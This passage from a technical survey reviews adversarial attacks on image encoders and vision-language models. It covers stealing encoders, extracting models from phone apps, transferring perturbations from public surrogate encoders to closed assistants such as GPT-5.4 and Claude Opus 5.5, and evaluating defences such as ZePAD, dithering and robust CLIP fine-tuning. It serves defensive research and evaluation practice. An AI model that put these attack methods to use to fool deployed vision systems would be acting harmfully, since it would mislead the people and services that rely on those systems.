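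An attacker who has both sets of weights may be unable to tell whether two networks compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. In practice, an attacker can compare the outputs on many inputs or try the attack.

### Stolen encoders

An attacker can query an encoder that a supplier rents out and train a surrogate encoder to produce the same feature vectors. Suppliers can make this harder by altering the vectors slightly, for example by rounding the features, adding noise or setting all but the largest features to zero. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to get around these defences.

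The attacker first trains a collection of encoders (128 in the experiments) and applies the known defences to their outputs. The attacker then uses pairs of altered and original vectors to train one set of networks to recognise which defence a supplier uses and another to restore the original vectors. The surrogate encoder learns from the restored vectors. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, against a combination of rounding and noise, where restoration raised the accuracy of a head on the surrogate encoder from 71.24% to 95.87%. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain against a single defence was from 62.33% to 78.59%.

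Ren and colleagues name adversarial attacks as one use for a stolen encoder, but they measure only the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Accuracy is a weak sign of similarity. If a victim classifies 80% of images correctly and a copy 78%, the two may agree on from 58% to 98% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. The surrogates also had a different architecture from the encoders they imitated. BESA may well produce copies good enough for adversarial attacks, but its published results do not show how well such attacks would transfer to the victim.

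### Models extracted from phone apps

An attacker can copy a model that runs on a phone without querying it, because the app contains the weights. But the software that runs these models usually cannot compute gradients, so some earlier researchers treated the models as black boxes and attacked them through surrogates. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao et al., 2024) presents REOM, a tool that converts the models into a format that supports gradient computation.

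A search of 173,905 Android apps yielded 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them, while REOM converted 226. On random inputs, the outputs of most converted models differed from the originals' by less than 0.001 of the output range, although some differed by up to 0.08. On nine image classifiers, accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

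Part of the difference comes from rounding. Phone models often store numbers as 8-bit integers, so a small change to the input may leave the rounded values unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. REOM replaces these integers with floating-point numbers, so the converted model has useful gradients where the original has none. This makes the copy easier to attack than the original, unlike in the sine example, where a small difference in outputs made the copy's gradient misleading. Athalye and colleagues used a similar replacement to attack thermometer encoding.

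Zhou and colleagues then attacked the nine classifiers with PGD and tested the adversarial images on the original phone models. For comparison, they also made adversarial images on surrogates, which were public models with similar structure and weights that they had fine-tuned. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of the untargeted attacks across the nine classifiers.

| L2 budget | Made on the converted model | Made on a fine-tuned surrogate |
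|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6%–89.0% | 0%–4.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.8%–96.1% | 0.2%–19.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.3%–100% | 2.0%–41.4% |

The paper's abstract highlights an increase in attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with a perturbation a hundred times smaller. Both figures are for the ImageNet classifier, but the first comes from attacks made on a surrogate with a perturbation budget of 1.0, and the second from attacks made on a converted model with a budget of 0.01. When both budgets were 1.0, the rates were 10.23% and 99.65%. Targeted attacks at that budget succeeded 72% to 100% of the time when made on converted models, and at most 11% of the time when made on surrogates.

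The rates at the smallest budget may be low because the original models resist such small changes, not because the converted models are poor copies. Zhou and colleagues could not check this because they could not run PGD on the original models. At a budget of 1.0, the converted models are nearly as good as surrogates can be for untargeted attacks.

A company that puts a downstream model on its customers' phones therefore gives away the head and any fine-tuned weights along with the encoder. REOM's 18 failures all involved operations that the converter could not match to standard ones, including some that the app's developers had written. Zhou and colleagues suggest that companies could make conversion harder by splitting a model into several files or disguising its operations, though this would slow the model down or use more memory. These measures rely on keeping the design secret, which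 Kerckhoffs warned against.

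## Whether an independently trained encoder can replace the true one

An attacker who can neither download the victim's encoder nor copy it can still download a different encoder that does the same job. CLIP and DINOv2 both turn photographs into features that a crop classifier could use, although their developers trained them separately and by different methods. The two are not functionally equivalent, so their gradients need not be similar. Whether an attack on one also fools a system built on the other depends on what the two learned in common. Pulfer and colleagues found that such attacks often failed to transfer, and in Musso and colleagues' tests they transferred between 8% and 56% of the time.

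### Why separately trained encoders might share a weakness

Suppose a function T converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, so that f_v(x) = T(f_s(x)) for every image x. By the chain rule, the victim's Jacobian is then the surrogate's multiplied by the Jacobian of T:

J_v(x) = J_T · J_s(x).

If a function T maps the surrogate encoder's features to the victim's, an attack that shifts the surrogate's features also shifts the victim's, unless T is constant in the direction of the shift. An approximate version of T may well exist, because developers often train encoders on similar photographs from the web and most training methods favour features that reflect what a picture shows.

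But an approximate T might fit ordinary photographs and fail on attacked ones. Small errors in the features can also come with large errors in the slopes, as in the sine example above. An attacker looks for whatever moves the surrogate's features most, which may be a quirk that no other encoder has.

If the victim is a vision-language model such as LLaVA, the attack must shift the features of an unfamiliar encoder, and that shift must change what the language model writes. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) marked the fifth of an image's patches that mattered most to each model. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches marked for both, divided by the number marked for either.

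The patches ranked highly by SigLIP overlapped by 0.16 with those ranked highly by a large CLIP model and by 0.10 with those of a smaller one, compared with about 0.11 for two random choices of patches. The overlap between LLaVA and the large CLIP model was also 0.11, no better than chance, even though LLaVA uses that type of encoder. The patches that matter to the encoder are thus a poor guide to the patches LLaVA uses when it generates text. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because an attack can also work through patches that neither model ranks highly.

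### Attacks on DINOv2 made with CLIP

Inkawhich and colleagues reported in 2023 what they believed was the first transfer between encoders trained by such different methods. Their feature-shift attack is based on cosine similarity and runs for 20 steps with a budget of 16/255. At each step it randomly resizes the image and keeps some momentum from earlier steps, two common techniques that make the attack depend less on one surrogate's quirks.

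The two victim models classified cat and dog breeds using a linear head on a frozen encoder. One encoder was a large DINOv2 model, and the other was SWAG, which Meta trained with weak supervision. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Surrogates | DINOv2 victim | SWAG victim |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP models and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
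| Two CLIP models and smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Two CLIP models were about as useful for attacking SWAG as a smaller SWAG model. A smaller DINOv2 model was far better than either alternative for attacking DINOv2. Attacks made on DINOv2 worked well against SWAG, but those made on SWAG had little effect on DINOv2. Mixing different kinds of encoder helped in every case.

Mixing surrogates also helped against eight CLIP models that classified images without a trained head. With the best single surrogate, average accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes was 39.8%. It fell to 25.8% when Inkawhich and colleagues added a second CLIP model, and to 20.5% when they also added DINOv2. These averages exclude the surrogates, so the set of victims changed slightly. Five of the eight models came from LAION, as did both CLIP surrogates, so many of the victims were closely related to the surrogates.

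The perturbation budget was twice that of most attacks described so far. In a comparison between LAION models, an attacker with the victim's own encoder often needed only about half the budget to do the same damage. A substitute from the same family can therefore be good enough for an attacker who is free to change the image more.

### Vision-language models with an unknown encoder

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, GDA, for victims whose encoder the attacker doesn't know. GPT-4o first writes a caption for the clean image. The attacker then uses CLIP to find the patches that the caption describes and runs PGD for 100 steps to do three things at once:

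- move the image's features away from those of the caption;
- move them away from those of the clean image;
- change the patches that match each noun in the caption.

The victim model describes the attacked image in a sentence. The attack counts as a success if another vision-language model, given the clean image and that sentence, judges that the sentence could not reasonably describe the image.

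Zhang and colleagues also varied the surrogate while keeping LLaVA as the victim, which comes close to directly testing how much an attacker gains from using the true encoder. The table compares GDA with Attack-Bard, an earlier feature-shift attack.

| Surrogate | Attack-Bard | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP (LLaVA's type of encoder) | 38.4% | 55.4% |
| Smaller CLIP | 21.0% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 24.6% | 34.2% |
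| DINOv2 | 16.4% | 19.6% |

With a smaller CLIP or SigLIP as the surrogate, GDA kept roughly two thirds of its original success rate, and with DINOv2 it kept about one third. Even the success rate in the table's top row is low for an attack through the victim's own encoder. Mei and colleagues' attack removed more than 90% of LLaVA's caption score with half the budget. The two attacks were scored differently, but the surrogate in the top row may also have been a different version of CLIP from the one inside LLaVA. If so, the table understates the value of having the exact encoder.

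With the large CLIP model as the only surrogate, GDA succeeded on 39.0% of images against Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% against InternVL3, two open models with their own encoders. It succeeded less often against closed models, on 16.6% of images for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised the rates for these closed models to only about 20%.

Success rates rose when Zhang and colleagues attacked three surrogate CLIP models together and randomly transformed the image at each step. GDA then succeeded 80.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against GPT-5.4. VT-Attack, an older attack, reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% with the same surrogates and transformations. So most of the improvement came from the extra surrogates and the transformations, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

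GDA's own contribution is smaller than it seems, because its budget of 8/255 is an average over the image. Every pixel may change by 1.6/255, and the rest of the budget goes to the patches that the caption describes. If those patches cover a quarter of the image evenly, pixels there may change by

1.6/255 + 4 × 6.4/255 = 27.2/255.

The other attacks had to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. When GDA had the same limit, its success rates were 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3, compared with 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% for VT-Attack. GDA's images scored at least as well as VT-Attack's on most measures of image quality.

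The success rates also include mistakes that the victim models would have made without an attack. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for captions of clean images, but they do for questions about text in images. GPT-4o got 19.4% of these questions wrong before the attack and 43.0% after it. For BLIP-2, an older open model, the reported success rate was 93.6%, but the model already got 88.8% of the questions wrong before the attack. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 attacked chest X-rays, but without its error rate on the original X-rays, it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

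For captions on GPT-4o, compressing the attacked images as JPEGs lowered the rate from 16.6% to 8.4%. Ordinary errors therefore probably account for at most half of the single-surrogate result and only a small part of the 80.0%. The judge seems fairly consistent, since four different judges agreed about 90% of the time on a sample of 100 captions, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with people on a large scale.

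### Making a closed model see a chosen picture

A targeted attack is less likely to succeed by accident. Inkawhich and colleagues tried one that started from random noise and altered it so that its features moved towards those of a class name. On a CLIP model that the attacker did not have, the attack produced the chosen class 77.8% of the time for pet breeds and 94.0% of the time for 20 ImageNet classes. But the altered image didn't have to look like any particular photograph, so the attack had no existing content to override.

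Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, report targeted attacks on real photographs. The attacker has a source image x_s and a target image x_t, and looks for a small change δ that makes several public encoders E₁, …, E_M see the target:

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x_s + δ), Eᵢ(x_t)).

An existing method, PRAFAttack, does this in 300 steps and also matches features from the encoders' middle layers. Shahgir and colleagues add SPARK, a small network trained on 50,400 image pairs to propose a starting perturbation, which PRAFAttack then improves. Their strongest version uses five surrogates: three CLIP models, DINOv2 and the image encoder of InternVL3-1B.

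The victim writes a short caption for the target image and another for the attacked image. A language model, Qwen-3.8-27B, rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the rating is 0.5 or more. The table gives success rates on ImageNet photographs and, for SPARK, also on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of objects.

| Victim | ImageNet, random start | ImageNet, SPARK start | ObjectNet, SPARK start |
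|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| Average of six open models | 72.6% | 76.2% | 59.6% |

Shahgir and colleagues describe these results as the state of the art. A threshold of 0.5 may accept captions that match only in part, but it isn't trivial to meet, since AnyAttack, an earlier attack, succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the open models under the same rule. The large differences between the closed models are hard to explain because the attackers don't know which encoders these models use or how they process images.

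These attacks depended on their budget of 16/255. With three surrogates and a random start, PRAFAttack succeeded against the open models 61.6% of the time at 16/255, but only 22.5% at 8/255. SPARK raised the 8/255 figure to just 25.4%. The targeted results on closed models therefore provide little evidence about attackers who must keep changes to 8/255.

One of the design tests also shows that an attack can fit its surrogates too well. SPARK runs the same small network four times. When Shahgir and colleagues used four separate networks instead, the perturbations matched the surrogates' features better but fooled the victims less often (50.8% of the time, versus 53.4%).

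### Changing the text as well as the image

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, report success against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with a far smaller image budget of 2/255. Their attack, SimVLA, uses one surrogate, ALBEF, a public model that relates images to text. But SimVLA also replaces one word in the image's caption, which someone attacking a crop classifier or photo service could not do.

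Most of the transfer seems to come from the replaced word. In one test, the victim, a CLIP model, had to find the right caption for a photograph. It lost 8.3% of its correct matches under an ordinary PGD attack on the image alone, 29.2% when one word was replaced and the image was left unchanged, and 52.5% under SimVLA. Halving SimVLA's image budget to 1/255 lowered its figure only to 47.6%, whereas replacing five words raised it to 93.9%.

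For the closed models, Ren and colleagues sent the changed image and caption to the victim and asked whether the two matched. They counted an answer of "mismatch" as a successful attack, and the rate was 56.4% for GPT-5.4 and 45.2% for GPT-5.5. But that answer may have been correct. If the attack replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption of a dog photograph, a model that isn't fooled should report a mismatch. Ren and colleagues instructed the victim to overlook small differences, but a changed main object is not a small difference.

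The ranking of older attacks adds to the doubt. SA-AET beat SGA in the caption search on CLIP, 37.8% to 32.4%, but lost to it on GPT-5.4, 31.5% to 49.7%. Something other than the strength of the transferred image attack must have affected the replies, so these results are not good evidence that a public encoder can replace the one in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

### Victims that resist transferred attacks

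The high success rates above were measured on victims that are either undefended or closed, in which case outsiders don't know whether they have a defence. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, which rely on transfer, queries or both, against eight well-known defences on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Even the most advanced attacks struggled against simple adversarially trained models. LGV, which attacks many slightly altered versions of a surrogate, is among the strongest transfer attacks, but its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the victim had a defence from 2020.

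This is a strong objection because the surrogates and victims here had more in common than CLIP and DINOv2 do. They were classifiers for the same dataset and classes, but that was evidently not enough once the victim had been trained to resist small perturbations. Models that did well against AutoAttack also did well against the black-box attacks.

Djilani and colleagues argue that earlier research overstated how easily attacks transfer. They list ten leading explanations of why attacks transfer and the experiments supporting each. Half of those experiments used only undefended victims, and several allowed large perturbations. One of the ten explanations is gradient similarity, which underlies Demontis and colleagues' rule.

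Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) also found little transfer of image attacks between vision-language models unless the models were very similar. PubDef kept most of its accuracy against attacks from unfamiliar public models. Image processing also weakened Zhang and colleagues' single-surrogate attack. Its success rate, averaged over eight victims, fell from 43.3% to 29.4% with JPEG compression and to 25.8% with DiffPure, although the researchers had not tried to get around either defence.

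An attacker facing a robust victim can choose a surrogate that is also robust. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that a tiny change can erase. An attack on an ordinary surrogate may use its perturbation budget on those patterns, which have little effect on a robust victim. The gradient of a robust surrogate points to changes that still affect a network after such training, so they are more likely to affect the victim.

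Djilani and colleagues' results fit this account. Robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and victims. For BASES, which combines several surrogates with a few queries, the success rate against the most robust victims rose about tenfold, from 1.26% to 12.55%, but about seven in eight attacks still failed. These gains agree with Fenaux and colleagues' results, and *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) also presents robust models as better surrogates.

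Ren and colleagues' attack did not weaken in the same way. Under this attack, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, lost 64.6% and 52.2% of their correct matches in the caption search, at least about as much as the ordinary CLIP model lost. This is not so surprising, because training on attacked images does not protect a model against a changed word.

### When a substitute comes close to the true encoder

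The studies differ in so many ways that their success rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Surrogates | Largest pixel change | Victims | What counted as success | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | One to three encoders | 16/255 | DINOv2, SWAG and CLIP classifiers | Wrong class | Dataset's labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three CLIP models | 8/255 on average | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5.4 | Caption does not fit the clean image | Another vision-language model |
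| Shahgir and colleagues | Five encoders | 16/255 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Caption resembles the target's | A language model |
| Ren and colleagues | ALBEF | 2/255, plus one word | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Victim reports a mismatch | The victim |
| Djilani and colleagues | Ordinary and robust models | 4/255 | Eight defences on ImageNet | Changed class | Victim's label before the attack |

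No study in the table compared untargeted attacks (any wrong answer) with targeted ones (a particular wrong answer) using the same surrogates, victim and budget. Targeted attacks should be harder, but Shahgir and colleagues' targeted attack on Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded more often than Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack on GPT-4o. Shahgir and colleagues used five surrogates instead of one and twice the budget, which probably made up for the harder goal.

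The first-order rule suggests why several surrogates help. Suppose each encoder's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all encoders share and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If the cosine between any two encoders' gradients is 0.1, the average gradient of k surrogates has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/k).

The cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.16 for three and 0.19 for five. For a small step under an L2 budget, going from one surrogate to five helps almost as much as doubling the budget. The cosine never exceeds 0.32, however many surrogates the attacker adds, because averaging removes the surrogates' quirks but not the victim's. If the surrogates are closely related, their quirks overlap and averaging removes less, which would explain why adding DINOv2 to two CLIP models helped even against other CLIP models.

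A substitute can come close to the true encoder if the victim is undefended, the budget is large and the attacker combines several encoders, at least one of them trained much like the victim's. The DINOv2 classifier met these conditions when the surrogates included a smaller DINOv2 model, and its accuracy fell to 2.5%. A single encoder trained by a different method is a much weaker substitute, as the results for attacking LLaVA through DINOv2 show. For closed models, the gap between the substitute and the true encoder is unknown because nobody outside the company can run the same attack through the true encoder, so even a 72% success rate could be far below what someone with the weights would achieve.

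## What a robustness evaluation should test and report

A company that builds a model has access to every part of it, so it can act as each kind of attacker and compare the results.

### The order in which the results must fall

Suppose that a white-box attacker, a grey-box attacker and a black-box attacker who relies on transfer have the same perturbation budget, test images and query limit. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge and run a less informed attacker's attack. If each of them uses the best attack available, robust accuracy R must therefore satisfy

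R_white ≤ R_grey ≤ R_transfer ≤ clean accuracy.

The last inequality holds because any attacker can leave an image unchanged. The query limits must be equal because a black-box attacker with 10,000 queries may do more damage than a grey-box attacker with none.

A company's hypothetical crop classifier has a robust accuracy of 20% under white-box attack, 35% under grey-box attack and 60% under transfer attack. Hiding the head adds 15 points, and hiding the encoder as well adds another 25. The company loses the 25 points as soon as an attacker identifies the encoder, which may take only a few hundred images, and the other 15 if the head leaks.

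Now suppose the grey-box attack had left only 15%. A white-box attacker could have run the same attack, so the white-box test was too weak and its 20% overstates the classifier's robustness. The true figure is at most 15%, and it is lower if the white-box attack succeeded on any images where the grey-box attack failed. Sampling error can't explain the reversal if both tests used the same trained model and images, because a white-box attacker could have succeeded on every image where the grey-box attack did.

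Even if measured accuracy falls as the attacker gains knowledge, as expected, the attacks may still be weak. Each figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, so the gaps between figures can be misleading. For example, accuracy might be 20% under a white-box attack and 35% under a grey-box attack that only shifts the features. If a grey-box attack with a stand-in head would have cut accuracy to 22%, hiding the head leaves accuracy at most 2 points above the white-box result, not 15.

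### ZePAD and the second encoder

In ZePAD, which Lei and colleagues published in February 2026, the two robustly fine-tuned public encoders and the locally trained third one each have their own head. ZePAD averages the class probabilities from the three heads, giving head i the weight

wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃), with cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5)),

where mᵢ is the highest probability that head i gives to any class. A confident head counts for more. The method relies on the locally trained encoder being more confident on clean images and the fine-tuned ones being more confident on attacked images.

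In the main tests, the attacker has one of the two public encoders. Lei and colleagues call a second set of tests "white-box" because the attacker has both. The attack was still AdvEncoder, with a budget of 10/255, and robust accuracy averaged 75.6% on STL-10 and 89.1% on house numbers over ten pairs of encoders. Lei and colleagues also tried four other attacks, including Ban and Dong's, but describe no attack on the heads, the locally trained encoder or the weighted average. Their "white-box" attacker is therefore a grey-box one. Even a grey-box attacker could do more, for example by running PGD separately on each image through both public encoders.

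Robust accuracy should be lower in the "white-box" test, but it was higher in 8 of the 12 cases for which the paper reports both kinds of test (two pairs of encoders on six datasets). With encoders pretrained by W-MSE and BYOL, it rose from 75.65% to 85.68% on house numbers. Lei and colleagues don't report run-to-run variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the second encoder did not reliably make the attack stronger.

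One comparison model, trained with TRADES, classified 50.50% of clean images correctly and 52.28% under the AdvEncoder attack. Because the attack didn't lower accuracy, we can learn little from this result about how robust the model is.

A real white-box attacker could target the weighting. Suppose the heads of both fine-tuned encoders still give the right class a probability of 0.6, but the attack makes the third head give a wrong class a probability of 0.99. The values of c are then 0.81, 0.81 and 4.31, so the third head gets 73% of the weight. The combined probability is at least 0.72 for the wrong class and about 0.17 for the right one. The third encoder has had no adversarial training, so it may be easy to attack in this way.

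An experiment by Lei and colleagues suggests that the weighting greatly affects robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 77.7% with ZePAD's formula and 75.8% with equal weights, but only 25.8% with weights based on entropy, another measure of confidence.

ZePAD's results, like Gen-AF's, are evidence of resistance to universal perturbations generated using public encoders. ZePAD's robustness to an attack on the whole system is unknown.

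### The dithering defence

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) alters the image before it reaches the encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the algorithm spreads the remaining 0.1 across neighbours it has not yet processed. This keeps the average brightness of each small area roughly the same. The defence can then blur the image to smooth out the dots dithering leaves.

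Rounding to so few levels removes much of a small perturbation. If rounding errors were not shared, a change of 3/255 would alter a rounded value only when the original value was within 3/255 of a rounding threshold. With three levels, about 5% of evenly distributed values are that close to a threshold.

The main tests used small frozen DINOv2 models with a perturbation budget of 3/255, less than half the budget in Pulfer and colleagues' feature-shift attacks. For classification, the attacker had the weights of both the encoder and head. The strongest attack, SIA, applies random changes such as resizing, rotation and noise to blocks of the image and averages the gradients, so that the perturbation is more likely to survive preprocessing. The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC.

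| Defence | Clean | PGD, unaware of defence | SIA, unaware of defence | SIA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% | – |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.32% | 84.80% | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

The informed attacker optimised through the rounding, using the approximate gradient that Athalye and colleagues used against other preprocessing defences. Belousov and colleagues tried five different numbers of rounding levels, rounding either at every step or with probability one half, and reported the lowest accuracy across these settings.

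The description of the informed attack doesn't mention the blur, and the results suggest that the attack left it out. When blur was the only defence, the informed attacker simulated rounding that the defence did not contain, and accuracy under PGD was still 87.68%. Yet a blur is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. An attacker could also look for smooth perturbations, which should survive both steps because dithering preserves average brightness and blurring barely changes smooth patterns.

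Other results also suggest that the informed attack was weak:

- When the attacker rounded at every step, the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under ordinary SIA. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to constant rounding, which they think constrains the gradients too much.
- With ten levels and no blur, accuracy was 3.67% under informed SIA and 2.10% under unaware SIA. The gap is small, but an informed attacker could simply have used the unaware attack.

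In an image search with a larger DINOv2 model and three-level dithering, the retrieval score was 88.58% on clean images and 88.85% under SIA attacks that did not account for the dithering. Belousov and colleagues describe this as near-perfect robustness, but it may only mean that the dithering disrupted perturbations that were not designed to withstand it.

The PaliGemma test covers a grey-box attacker who used only the SigLIP encoder and did not know about the dithering. Without a defence, SIA cut the caption score, which compares captions with human ones, from 24.85 to 5.79. With three-level dithering and blur, the score was 18.73 on clean images and 16.59 under attack. For DINOv2, the 77.33% is an upper bound, and an attack through both the rounding and the blur might lower it considerably.

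### Robustly fine-tuned CLIP encoders

A developer can also fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples so that others can use it without adding their own defence. If the developer releases the new weights, attackers can download them too, so a test has to use the new encoder's gradients.

TeCoA trains the encoder to match adversarial ImageNet images with phrases that name the right class. FARE, which needs no labels, searches for perturbations that push the features as far as possible from their clean values and trains the encoder to keep the perturbed and clean features close. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, AdvFLYP, which follows CLIP's original training by matching adversarial images with their captions, using one million image-text pairs from the web. A fuller version also penalises large changes in the features and in the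 similarity scores between images and captions.

Xing and colleagues tested a small CLIP model on 14 datasets without training a head. The attacker knew the encoder, the class phrases and the correct labels, and could change each pixel value by up to 1/255. The table gives average accuracy. They retrained the earlier methods themselves, so the figures may differ from those of the original encoders.

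| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, fuller version | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

These results are white-box, but they use a very small attack budget. Under AutoAttack, the fuller version of AdvFLYP fell to 20.35% accuracy at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255, while TeCoA fell to 16.57% and 2.49%. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. At 1/255, AdvFLYP kept 78.50% accuracy on STL-10 but only 5.73% on aircraft types.

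The results for TGA-ZSR, which guides the encoder's attention with text, show why an evaluation should state which attack was used. TGA-ZSR was the second-best encoder in the table under PGD but had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, report 28.89% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same budget. They fine-tuned it on Tiny-ImageNet instead of ImageNet and tested it on a slightly different set of tasks, but neither paper establishes whether these differences explain the gap. Anyone who downloads a TGA-ZSR encoder needs to know which data and settings produced it, and would be wise to repeat the test.

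Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, trains the encoder on images that an attack has pushed away from several descriptions of the class at once. Over 15 datasets not used in training, its accuracy was 55.27% on clean images, 35.35% under PGD and 30.06% under AutoAttack, both at 1/255.

The SAFT paper reports that many attacks on CLIP depend on the wording of the class phrase, a finding that led to the method. Its adversarial examples for six animal classes were made by lowering each image's similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". All the examples lowered that similarity, but only 64.8% lowered similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% did so when the comparison also used separate parts of the image.

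Keeping a zero-shot classifier's prompt wording private can protect it from an attacker who guesses a single phrase, though a lower similarity score doesn't always change the predicted class. A grey-box test should average the attack over several plausible phrases, as SAFT does in training.

A company that adds its own head or continues fine-tuning has to test the finished system, because none of the figures for these encoders applies to it. A new head may rely on features that an attacker can still easily change, and further training on clean images may undo some of the robustness.

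The table compares what the attackers in these tests had and knew.

| Result | What the attacker had | Did the attack take account of the defence? | Budget | Accuracy or score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZePAD on STL-10, "white-box" test | Both public encoders, but not the heads or third encoder | No | 10/255 | 75.64% |
| Dithering and blur, DINOv2 | Encoder and head | Rounding yes, blur apparently not | 3/255 | 77.33% |
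| Dithering and blur, PaliGemma | Image encoder | No | 3/255 | Caption score of 16.59 |
| AdvFLYP, fuller version | Fine-tuned encoder and class phrases | Yes | 1/255 | 37.74% |

AdvFLYP has the lowest percentage but underwent the most demanding test for its budget. Ranking the defences by the last column would favour those tested against the weakest attackers.

### Whether to disclose a defence

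A company that publishes robustness results also tells attackers that it has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much this disclosure harms the company, using a game in which the company chooses a defended or an undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate. The table gives the average error rate of the company's model on ImageNet under one transfer attack, VNI-FGSM.

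| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the company keeps its choice secret, it can do slightly better by using an undefended model with some probability q. The best q makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

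58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so the announcement raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, the announcement raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and did not raise it in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the announcement did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

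Fenaux and colleagues see these small losses as a warning. In their game, the attacker learns only whether the model has a defence, and even that sometimes helps the attack. They suspect a company could gain more from secrecy if it switched between several defences.

There are also good reasons to disclose that a model is defended. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a secret should be easy to replace after a leak, but a company can't easily replace the fact that it defends its model. Secrecy also helps only while the attacker is unsure whether the model is defended. If most companies defend their models, an attacker will choose a defended surrogate even without an announcement. Finally, the best strategy in the example would require the company to use an undefended model about a fifth of the time, which may be hard to justify to its customers.

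Secrecy can also hide mistakes from the company itself. In Fenaux and colleagues' data, the error from testing with only undefended surrogates was 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet, much more than the loss from disclosure in their game. Outsiders can spot such mistakes only if they know how the company tested its model. For instance, anyone can check the order of ZePAD's results because Lei and colleagues published them separately for each pair of encoders.

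The game does not measure the harm from explaining how a defence works, which could be greater than the harm from admitting that it exists. A company worried about this could give the details to independent testers in confidence and publish their findings.

### What to report

Readers can tell which attackers a result covers only if the company states the following:

- The encoder and its exact version. A vague name such as "CLIP" or "TGA-ZSR" may cover several encoders.
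- What the company froze and what it trained. "Fine-tuned" is too vague, because full fine-tuning and LoRA can differ greatly in how much protection they give.
- What the attacker had, item by item: the released weights, the fine-tuned weights, the head, labelled examples, the preprocessing and the defence. Labels such as "white-box" are not enough, as ZePAD's tests show.
- The surrogates that the tester tried, including defended ones. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, a defended surrogate's own robustness was a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transferred, so trying only the most robust one is not enough.
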